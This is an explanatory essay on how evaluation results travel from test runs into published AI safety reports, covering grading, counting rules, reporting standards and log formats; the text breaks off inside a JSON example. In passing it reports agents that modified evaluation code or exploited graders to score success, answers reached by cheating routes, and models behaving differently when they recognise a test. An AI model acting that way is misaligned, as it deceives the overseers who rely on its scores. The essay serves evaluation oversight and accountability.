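# Tracing the provenance of evaluation data into published AI safety reports

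## How an evaluation result reaches a published safety report

AI developers publish evidence about a model's dangers in safety reports, which they call system cards, model cards or risk reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one language model, runs to more than 300 pages. It reports results on biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research and the model's own conduct, along with ordinary benchmark scores in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra also draws on tasks from the company's own work. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

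The company that built the model writes the report and does much of the testing. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff ran every evaluation except where the card names an outside tester, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

Developers use these results to decide on release and safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, is the industry's own account of the practice. Developers name in advance certain abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, that would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. A capability threshold is the level at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards, and developers test whether a new model has reached it. Sometimes a comparison with an older model is enough. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical and biological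 risk than Mythos 5, so it gave Opus 5 the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (its "CB-1" level) but not with novel ones ("CB-2"), and conceded that the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for previous models.

Outsiders see the results as finished numbers. When OpenAI announced Astra, it reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Astra did so in 0% of cases, and Sol, "without production safeguards", did so in 48%. To check the 0%, a reader would need to know how many attempts it covers, who or what decided that an attempt had stayed in bounds, and whether Astra also ran without its safeguards, which the sentence in the announcement doesn't make clear. This kind of information is the result's provenance, the record of where it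 came from, what happened to it before publication, and who was responsible.

### From tasks to logs

The evaluation pipeline is the sequence of steps from a set of test tasks to a published result. Developers have no standard procedure for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its call for comments on a draft guide, that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. The comment period ran until the end of March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) lists in detail what each step should leave behind. Ten members, including the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, wrote it for outside evaluators and for tests with automatic grading, so it doesn't bind developers, but it is a fair measure of what a careful developer would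 keep.

The pipeline starts with a task set, which contains the questions or assignments and their correct answers or scoring criteria. The task set should have a version number and a written statement of what the tasks should measure. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the model's best performance. If they then report the score on the same tasks, it may overstate the model's ability. The network's members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20 to 30% unseen for the final result. Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can similarly inflate a score.

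Someone then picks a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training. The record of this step is an identifier for that exact version and a note of whether its safeguards were on. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several checkpoints, including "helpful-only" ones without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Results in the card come from the final version unless otherwise specified, but many of the dangerous-capability results come from whichever checkpoint scored highest. Reporting the highest score is the cautious choice for a safety claim, but that score may come from a model that no customer ever uses, and the best of several noisy scores will tend to be higher than the same checkpoint would get on a repeat.

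The harness is the software that presents tasks to the model, gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line, and collects its answers. It should record a commit hash (an identifier for the exact state of the code), the prompts, the list of tools and the settings. Seemingly trivial differences in these can change the result considerably. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, gathered cases from several testing organisations. Errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some evaluations, and supplying a missing tool frequently improved performance by over 10%. Another such setting is the token budget, which limits how long the model may work (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). Six days after the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company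 corrected the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". The changelog records no change to the score, but anyone who had tried to reproduce it with a million tokens would have been running a different test.

A run is one attempt by the model at one task. Each run should carry a tag for its purpose, because the same harness produces debugging runs, tuning runs and the runs that count towards the result, and their files look alike. The evaluators choose how many attempts to allow per task. They have reason to allow several, because answers vary between attempts even at "temperature zero", the setting that should remove randomness. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, is harder to control. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and it may do so without mentioning the test in its output.

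The surviving record of an evaluation run is its log, which contains the prompts, outputs, tool calls, settings and score. Kirgis and colleagues want logs to include the grader's input, criteria and decision as well. They also point out that even what the model saw can be hard to reconstruct, since its instructions come partly from the benchmark, partly from the software around the model and partly from the model's provider. The data evaluators keep determines which mistakes anyone can find later, and some of those mistakes are large. On HCAST, a set of tasks from the testing organisation METR, a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

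### From logs to a score

A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores each run, in the simplest case as a success or a failure. The record consists of the scoring criteria, the grader's version and its decision on every run. Grading choices matter most when a run is hard to classify. A refusal shows little about a model's ability, but graders often mark it as a failure. A model can also pass without doing the task. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs, and agents that modified the evaluation code to report success. Such a run is worthless as a measure of skill, but its log may be the most important in the set as evidence of the model's conduct.

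When a server fails or a tool does not load, evaluators may drop the run or repeat it, and the failed run does not count as evidence. They should keep a list of the excluded runs with a reason for each, and preferably a rule for exclusions written before anyone saw the scores. The timing matters because a team that already knows its model is just above a threshold has a motive to examine the successes more closely than the failures.

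Aggregation combines the verdicts into one figure, and the record should include the formula and the code that applied it. An average over all runs estimates how often the model succeeds. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a threat in which the attacker can keep trying. Pass^k requires all k attempts to succeed, which suits a product that has to work every time. The choice of measure can change the figure substantially. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what compiled software does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

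Suppose a developer gives a model 50 hacking tasks and four attempts at each, for a total of 200 runs. The grader marks 60 runs as successes, spread across 28 of the 50 tasks. Another 20 runs crash before the model can finish. The team then reads the logs and finds that in 10 of the 60 successes, the model exploited the grader and never did the task.

| Counting rule (invented data) | Calculation | Result |
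|---|---|---|
| All runs, grader's verdicts as they stand | 60 / 200 | 30% |
| Crashes excluded | 60 / 180 | 33.3% |
| Crashes excluded, exploits counted as failures | 50 / 180 | 27.8% |
| Crashes and exploits both excluded | 50 / 170 | 29.4% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 28 / 50 | 56% |

All of these figures are calculated correctly, and a reasonable person could defend any of them. Excluding a crash makes sense if the equipment failed, but less sense if the model caused the crash, say by filling the machine's memory. Counting an exploit as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, while excluding it treats that as unknown. The team could also repeat the 20 crashed runs, which would put the first figure between 30% and 40%. The 56% is the least robust figure. If the ten exploits were the only successes on ten different tasks, 18 solved tasks would remain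 and the figure would drop to 36%. To report reliability, a team could count the tasks the model solved four times out of four. With 60 successes spread over 28 tasks, that is ten at most, or 20%.

A confidence interval does not help with this. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, the range to expect if someone repeated the test with other, similar questions. For the invented 30%, treating all 200 runs as independent gives roughly 24% to 36%, which includes all four per-run figures. The proper interval is probably wider, since attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. NIST's report AI 800-3 uses data from 22 models to illustrate a statistical method that in many cases quantifies such uncertainty more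 precisely. But the interval describes chance variation in tasks and answers, whereas the team chooses between 27.8% and 33.3% with every log available to it.

### From a score to a page

Suppose the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards at 30%. The model reaches that threshold whether the crashes are counted or dropped, but falls below it if the exploits are also excluded. Staff should therefore record the threshold as it stood before the test, the exact figure they compared with it, and who made the decision.

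Real thresholds are seldom this mechanical. Under the procedure Anthropic describes for Claude Opus 4.6, as of February 2026, specialist teams tested the model and reported their findings, a separate team reviewed and criticised the report, and the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the determination. Anthropic could straightforwardly rule out the need for its next tier of protections, ASL-4, if a model scored below certain levels on benchmarks of automated AI research. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those levels. The company ruled it out anyway, mainly on qualitative impressions of the model and a survey of its own employees. Tracing every benchmark figure in the system card back to its logs would therefore not reveal the main grounds for that decision.

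The drafting stage should leave a record of the review comments and a link from each number in the text to the analysis that produced it. Without such links, small errors get into the report. Anthropic had to correct the Opus 4.6 card's score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. In the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, it changed the executive summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section. It also admitted that the card had described a change in grading for the BenchCAD benchmark that was not yet in the runs whose scores it had published. The published number was correct, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed that its stated provenance was wrong.

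Redaction removes what could help an attacker. ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous test questions, successful attack methods, and test sets that could leak into training data, and to explain instead how they built and validated the tests. Whoever redacts a report should keep an uncut version and a list of the cuts with reasons. Removing a method doesn't change a score but can make it impossible to check, and removing an entire result changes the impression the remaining results give. The material may also be in a separate document. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers readers to its August Risk Report, published in redacted form, for part of its reasoning.

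Publication should leave a dated, fixed version of the document. At this stage, the developer chooses which of the available numbers to put in the headline and what to put next to it. In the invented case, the developer could truthfully print either 27.8% or 56%.

A corrected result goes back through the earlier steps, and a changelog should record the old value, the new value and the reason for the change. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, an improved cheating detector showed that Opus 4.6 had reached some answers by unintended routes. In the single-agent version, Anthropic marked three such answers as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the version with several agents working together, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks, reran those 11 problems and counted the eight that came out right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.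 Had it marked all 11 as wrong, as it did with the flagged single-agent answers, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%. The differences are tiny, and Anthropic deserves credit for a changelog detailed enough for anyone to make this calculation.

### Writing the provenance down

A general vocabulary for such histories has existed for over a decade. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, edited the provenance model of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets standards for the web. The core of the model has three types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, and the word covers physical objects and abstract ideas as well as computer files. An activity takes place over a stretch of time and does something to entities or with them. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece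 of software. Activities use entities and generate new ones. In the consortium's notation, the 27.8% from the invented example looks like this:

```
entity(ex:tasks-v1)
entity(ex:checkpoint-7)
entity(ex:logs, [ prov:type='prov:Collection' ])
entity(ex:counting-rule, [ prov:type='prov:Plan' ])
entity(ex:score, [ ex:value="27.8%" ])

activity(ex:testing)
activity(ex:counting)
agent(ex:harness, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
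agent(ex:eval-team, [ prov:type='prov:Organization' ])

used(ex:testing, ex:tasks-v1)
used(ex:testing, ex:checkpoint-7)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:testing, ex:harness, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:logs, ex:testing)

used(ex:counting, ex:logs)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:counting, ex:eval-team, ex:counting-rule)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:score, ex:counting)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:score, ex:logs)
```

The most important line links the counting to a team and to a plan, PROV's word for a set of steps that an agent intends to follow. The plan would contain the sentence "exclude crashes, count exploits as failures". Without that line, a reader could still trace the score back to the logs, but after counting 60 successes in 200 runs, they would not know why the reported score isn't 30%.

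One can follow these links in two directions, which auditors call vouching and tracing. Vouching starts from a published figure and goes back to the records that should support it, which exposes unsupported figures. Tracing starts from a source record and goes forward to see whether it reached the report, which exposes omitted runs.

Moreau and Missier point out that when an activity uses one thing and produces another, the product does not necessarily derive from the thing used. A painter, for example, may mix a paint that never touches the canvas. Similarly, the team read the logs of the 20 crashed runs but left the runs out of the score. A record that listed only what the score derives from would omit them, and an auditor needs the list of everything the counting used. PROV also treats a correction as a "revision", a new entity that derives from the old one, so the old value stays on file.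 And it allows a set of provenance statements to count as an entity (a "bundle") with its own author and date. This matters for safety reports because the author of the provenance record would normally be the developer whose claim is in question.

### Three views on how to make the number traceable

PROV provides a standard way to describe provenance, but it doesn't require anyone to keep such a record or show it to others. Views differ on where the effort should go. One view is that developers should publish fuller reports. ISED, for example, asks evaluators to disclose purpose, method, model settings and uncertainty by default. Another view focuses on the underlying records. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue that readers cannot reliably trace an aggregate claim to its evidence, and they want software to connect scores to structured data about the runs. An attestation,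 a signed statement that an artefact or computation is what someone claims it to be, could protect such data against later changes. A third view is that reports and data are not enough without someone who has access inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors who verify developers' claims with deep, secure access to non-public information. Such an auditor might begin with a process map, a diagram that shows each step, handover and decision and who is responsible for it.

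The three views disagree about whether there is a stable pipeline to trace. A reporting template or a log format depends on the steps staying much the same from one model to the next. If the steps change with every release, someone has to look at the process directly. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020), in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, described the life cycle of a machine-learning system as a chain of separate stages, but conceded that the boundaries blur where training and testing intertwine.

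They also disagree, less openly, about whether evaluation data serves only one purpose. The runs behind a safety claim may also have helped engineers find bugs, managers choose between checkpoints, or a marketing team compare products. A record that suits one of these uses can leave out what another needs. On who may see the records, ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need every detail of a vulnerability to fix it. PROV could accommodate this distinction because its statements need only a log's identifier, not its contents. An outsider could then confirm that the logs behind the 27.8% exist, but would still have to take someone else's word for what they contain.

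## The case for fuller published reports

Anyone can read a published report, whereas logs and an auditor's working papers usually stay with the people who made them. Supporters of fuller reports want every result to come with enough detail for an informed reader to judge it without asking the developer for more, which sometimes takes only one extra sentence. In its April 2025 report on the o3 model, OpenAI gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the answer format hid a difference between the models. OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio's recommended format, published after the o3 report, requires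 them to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, so a specialist might have suspected that the easier version could no longer separate the two models, but most readers would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

Publishing this kind of detail arguably takes little extra work, because the developer already has it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote sample entries for their reporting standard and found that many needed only a few sentences. They also point out that in-house teams and outside testers often work under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. National AI safety institutes already receive details that the public doesn't, but a public report shows the method to many more people who might spot an error. Publishing in advance what score it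 would consider dangerous also makes it harder for a company to change its mind later without anyone noticing. Medicine has long had reporting guidelines for clinical trials, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019.

### From model cards to audit cards

In the same year, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, a common format in which developers describe a model, its performance and its evaluation results. The format spread widely, though the name now covers very different documents. According to TAIRC's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, one organisation may use "system card" for a description of an application's architecture, and another for an account of a model's tests, safeguards and release decision. Other formats document different subjects. IBM's FactSheets describe a whole service and its supply chain,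 according to the University of Göttingen's *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared*.

Audit cards describe the circumstances of an evaluation. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that even a technically rigorous test can mislead if the reader doesn't know who ran it, with what access and under what contract. They use "audit" for any formal evaluation by an organisation, including a developer's test of its own model, and accept that the information can go in a system card instead of a separate document. They built the audit card template from 25 earlier works on evaluation and refined it through interviews with ten practitioners and policy researchers.

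Three principles apply throughout the card. Evaluators should justify their choices, for example by explaining why a set of hacking puzzles is a fair stand-in for a real attack. They should state their assumptions, such as what kind of attacker they have in mind and what counts as good performance. And they should admit the limitations of the test, including what nobody can reasonably conclude from it. The card then has six types of information:

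- Who the evaluators are, meaning their expertise and background. They can give this anonymously or for the group as a whole.
- What they evaluated and why: the model alone or with the software around it, what it can do or what it tends to do, and what would make the result obsolete (more training, say).
- How they evaluated it, including why success on the test indicates the ability in question and how to read the scores.
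- Their access and resources. Could they examine the model's internals or only its answers, were the safeguards on, and how much time, money and computing power did they have?
- The integrity of the process, which covers how the developer chose the evaluators, who paid them, and any contracts or confidentiality agreements that restrict what they may publish.
- Review and communication, including whether anyone independent checked the methods and where readers can send corrections.

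Most of this is missing from an ordinary benchmark table, and some of it would also be missing from the logs, such as who paid and who chose the testers. For example, a complete record of 200 runs would not show that the testers had three days to prepare them.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM is far more detailed and much narrower in scope. Its first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test items) for chemical and biological capabilities. It is not sufficient for experiments that measure how much a model helps people, or for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and chose 28 criteria in six categories.

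| Category | Criteria | What the report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat behind each test; the scores that would indicate or rule out danger; an example question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of items; answer format and scoring method; origin and checking of the answer key; who or what graded the answers, how, and with what agreement |
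| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact model versions; safeguards active during the test; techniques for getting the model's best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Representative statistics; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, with the recruitment and testing of the participants; or a different comparison, with the reasons for it |
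| Interpretation of results | 5 | The overall conclusion and its evidence; what would falsify it; near-term predictions; time allowed for interpretation before release; notable disagreements |

Not every criterion applies to every test. Of the nine on construction and grading, three are for tests graded by humans and three are for tests graded by models. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting its fuller version. For the criterion on which scores would indicate danger, the minimum is to say whether the test could provide strong evidence either way. For full credit, the developer must give the score ranges, justify them briefly, and disclose whether it set them before or after the test. In one of the paper's invented examples, undergraduates in science and technical subjects score 60%. The developer registers in advance that a score below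 60% would indicate that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, while a score above 60% would indicate only that the model needs further testing. This asymmetry is reasonable because multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work, so failing them is more informative than passing them.

The criteria for reporting on grading are similarly concrete. If a model grades the answers, the report should identify it, because models have tended to give higher marks to answers from their own family. The report should also describe any check against human graders. In the sample entry, three microbiologists regrade 192 of 1,920 answers, and their grades have a correlation of about 0.8 with the automatic grader's. A reader can then see that someone checked the grader on a tenth of the answers.

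STREAM gives credit only for what is in the report itself. A developer that leaves out a human comparison score gets no credit for it, even if anyone could find the score in the original benchmark paper. A complete report spares readers from having to assemble the evidence for a single result from several documents. But the standard assesses only reporting, so a developer can earn full marks for a complete description of a useless test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the scores to judge whether a model is safe.

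### What the published documents contained

Staufer and colleagues applied their template to 20 reports in the first version of their paper. The reports date from October 2023 to February 2025 and include developers' model papers and system cards as well as work by outside testers such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. They scored each report 0, 1 or 2 on the three principles and six types of information. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30), scope (1.25) and method (1.15), and worst on access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Only three of the 20 disclosed anything about how the developer selected evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those three mostly described the people who supplied human comparison scores. None of the 20 gave a condition under which its results would become obsolete. Scores varied widely even within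 one company, with the averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

Staufer and colleagues concede that the scale is coarse. The average also gives a point for describing a test's scope the same weight as a point for disclosing a conflict of interest. The sample includes documents such as the Llama 3 paper, which Meta wrote primarily to present a model rather than to report an audit. The zeros are probably more reliable than the averages, since two readers will rarely disagree about whether a document mentions payment. As in STREAM, a high score doesn't necessarily mean good work, because an organisation gets full marks for review if it admits that nobody reviewed its evaluation and explains why.

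Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score every chemical and biological benchmark in three reports from April to June 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met at least in part by at least one report, and eight were met in full. Individual benchmarks scored much lower. The best-documented benchmark in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least in part. In the o3 report, one benchmark met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22, and no benchmark in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. None of the three companies gave an example question, full details of how it elicited the model's performance, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusion wrong.

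Some gaps would be easy to close, because one company had already reported what another left out. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its VCT result but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the baseline but no intervals. The lack of example questions is harder to excuse. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and its description doesn't make clear whether they test recall of facts or the ability to plan.

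This is the most careful of the audits. For most evaluations, two of the three authors graded independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then settled disagreements, by vote if necessary, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. However, all three had helped write STREAM, and they found that applying it required subjective judgement despite their efforts to avoid that. They also chose unusually detailed reports, so the results probably make the industry look better than it is.

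The three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed. Scores for 2026 reports would show whether the standard has changed anything, but none seem to be public. Some individual documents from 2026 contain part of what it requires. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio states that it tested two pre-release checkpoints between 2 and 9 April with the biological content filter switched off. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it built a test of disallowed content around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Both disclosures are good practice, but two examples can't establish a trend.

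Two other studies started from individual claims. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and assessed whether a reader could validate each one from the information released with it. On a rubric with six fields, 21% were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the evaluation setting. Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept. The 21% is only about 13 claims, and even if the 61 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%.

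In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD policy. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers of all sizes share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worse, with 26.3% well supported, 28.1% unsubstantiated and nearly half in between. The interval around the 38.1% figure, from 33.5% to 42.8%, accounts for variation in which claims were sampled, but not for how strictly a grader applies "well supported".

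Each study found that missing details about the test are a frequent problem. EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, which covers a much larger collection, reports that 78% of benchmark results have at least one undisclosed setup item. Averaging 21% and 38% would be a mistake, as would concluding that large developers do worse than the cards on Hugging Face, because a claim can have decent support and still be impossible to verify from public information.

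### From a score to a safety claim

A report can describe every test properly and still fail to explain why the model is safe. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for this. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but not yet able to. However, on the four biology tests OpenAI reported for o3, the model scored close to the maximum on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why it still judged o3 to be below the threshold, or what result would have changed that judgment.

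The Gemini report had a similar gap. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests and compared the model only with earlier Geminis. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the VCT comparison favours the model because the experts took a harder version. These results don't prove that Gemini was dangerous, but they do mean that Google DeepMind needed to argue why a model that matches experts on these tests would not help an attacker much, and readers couldn't find that argument in the test results.

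One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argued that current tests don't require a model to remember things over long periods or to keep learning, so even very high scores may be weak evidence of how useful it is in practice. On this view, the companies were right to demand extremely high scores before declaring a danger. The commenter still thought that Anthropic should have been more open about its reasoning. I can't reconcile the argument with the published reports, because if high scores mean so little, they shouldn't be the main evidence for or against danger.

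Stein-Perlman also argues that the scores are often too low because developers' tests don't bring out their models' full abilities. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on a subset of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but METR had scored the same model at 0.51. Meta ruled out dangerous hacking abilities in one of its models, but other researchers repeated the tests with better methods and raised performance on one set from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's evidence for that had been worthless. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that these examples are cherry-picked, since the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison.

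The number of attempts can matter just as much. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research and development, with one attempt per task, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72. Repeated attempts alone could explain a jump of this size. If the score were a simple success rate and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 15% of the time would succeed at least once in eight attempts about 73% of the time. The higher figure is the relevant one for a researcher who can run the model repeatedly and keep the best output. A reader who sees 0.15 without the number of attempts will badly underestimate the model.

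### Whether the published scores are accurate

None of this means that developers invent their numbers. The research organisation Epoch AI tested eight models from eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compared its results with the published scores. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the largest was 2.8 percentage points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%.

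The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations, but it can't rule out small ones. Epoch's standard errors are between 2 and 3.2 points, so a developer would have to overstate its score by roughly 4 to 6 points for the comparison to detect it. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch's. The seven averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, but chance could easily produce that difference.

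GPQA is also an easy case because outsiders can get the questions and a developer's temptation is to exaggerate the score. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score is more convenient, and a developer can get one without misreporting anything by giving the model one attempt and poor tools. If the questions are private, nobody outside can repeat the test. Epoch's result addresses a suspicion that Stein-Perlman didn't raise. He accepts that the companies got the scores they reported, but disputes how they got them and what they concluded from them.

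### Details that could help an attacker

A stronger objection to fuller reports is that some details are dangerous. A question about modifying a virus, printed with a good answer, could help the malicious users the test is concerned with. STREAM allows developers to black out the sensitive parts of an example as long as readers can still tell how complex the task is. One of its sample entries removes the pathogen, the gene and the protocol, but keeps the question's structure, the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's place in the difficulty ranking.

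Where redaction isn't enough, the developer can give the details to an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, and include that body's attestation in the report. The developer then loses no points for omitting the details. This is a sensible compromise, but it gives up part of the original idea, because readers must rely on someone who has seen the evidence instead of judging it themselves.

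The objection also applies to only some of the missing details. The number of questions, the number of attempts, the human baseline and the score that would have changed the company's conclusion are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Many of the details that Reed and colleagues found missing were of this kind.

### Runs that never reach the report

Even a complete report is the developer's own account. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which is about disclosures of training data, recommends that governments not require disclosures that are impossible to verify unless they also create the means to support verification. Disclosures about evaluations raise the same problem. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge it but see explicit disclosure as a first step, since other fields deal with false statements through formal scrutiny and sometimes in court. A company is at least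 easier to hold to a specific claim that it has put in writing.

McCaslin and colleagues support their case for transparency with scandals from other industries. In two of them, Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. A standard template for reporting tests would not have stopped a company from rigging the test or withholding the data.

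Omissions are harder to detect. In the invented hacking test, the developer could report 180 runs and a score of 27.8%, along with the grader, the harness, the model version and a confidence interval. The field for the number of runs would be filled in, but readers couldn't tell that another 20 runs had crashed. A developer could also leave out an entire evaluation. STREAM scores only the evaluations in a report, so leaving out a test that went badly doesn't lower the score. McCaslin and colleagues cite research that found companies testing several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and they worry that something similar could happen with safety tests.

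Better links between a report's text and its data help readers check published numbers, but not trace runs that the report leaves out. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions, was published with a ledger that connects every sentence and table cell to a line in a frozen file. The paper acknowledges that independent human checking has been only partial, but anyone with the files can verify a number in minutes. However, the ledger starts from the sentences in the paper, so a run that never led to a sentence has no entry.

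## The case for machine-readable and tamper-evident records

Software that keeps a record during the evaluation builds it from the runs rather than from the finished report. The harness opens an entry when it launches a run, and the entry remains whether the model succeeds, fails or crashes the machine. Nobody has to remember to record the run, and because the entry exists before anyone knows the final score, there is less temptation to leave out an unfavorable run.

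Software also copies settings more reliably than people do. The token budget that Anthropic had to correct in its Claude Opus 4.8 card was presumably already in a configuration file, and copying it automatically from there would have made the correction unnecessary. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and similar documents from Microsoft and Google. All of them rely heavily on manually written text, and the paper recommends a move towards machine-readable content.

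Researchers can also use a full record to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the report was written, while a reporting template covers only what its designers foresaw. If someone builds a better cheating detector next year, they can apply it to this year's runs only if the transcripts still exist.

### What the software stores

Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log of each evaluation to a folder on the user's machine by default, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*, a page of the framework's documentation. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes four levels at which a user can turn those logs into tables. Inspect's word for a run is "sample".

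| Level | One row for each | Contents include |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | log | task, model, scores |
| Sample | run | input, metadata, scores, errors |
| Message | message within a run | role of the sender, content |
| Event | event within a run | type, timing, content |

For the invented hacking test, the sample level would have 200 rows, 20 of them with an error. Anyone with those rows could compute the 30%, the 33.3% and the 56% from the earlier table. Computing the 27.8% also requires the messages, because only the transcript shows that the model exploited the grader in ten of its successes. This is easy to overlook, since UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lets users load only a log's header and skip the runs. Docent, a transcript-search program from the research organisation Transluce, can also read these files, and it imports each run with its identifier, attempt number, correct answer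 and raw score.

Inspect records only what happens inside Inspect, but developers build agents with many other tools. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, propose a small common interface through which any agent would report its visible output, its tool calls and some background for auditors. A test could then run unchanged on agents from different frameworks. They call the protocol early-stage and leave its validation to future work. It also has a weakness as evidence, because the agent's side supplies the list of tool calls, whereas a harness between the agent and its tools can make its own list.

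### A common format for results

Logs from different frameworks are incompatible, and many published results come without a log at all. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, designed one format for all of them, with feedback from about 150 researchers. Each record covers one evaluation, from whatever source, in five blocks: who produced the result and how, which model they tested, the settings, the scores, and optionally the individual runs in a separate file. A simplified record for the invented test might look like this:

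```
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "model_info": { "id": "example-lab/checkpoint-7" },
  "generation_config": {
    "generation_args": { "temperature": 1.0 }
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "metric_config": {
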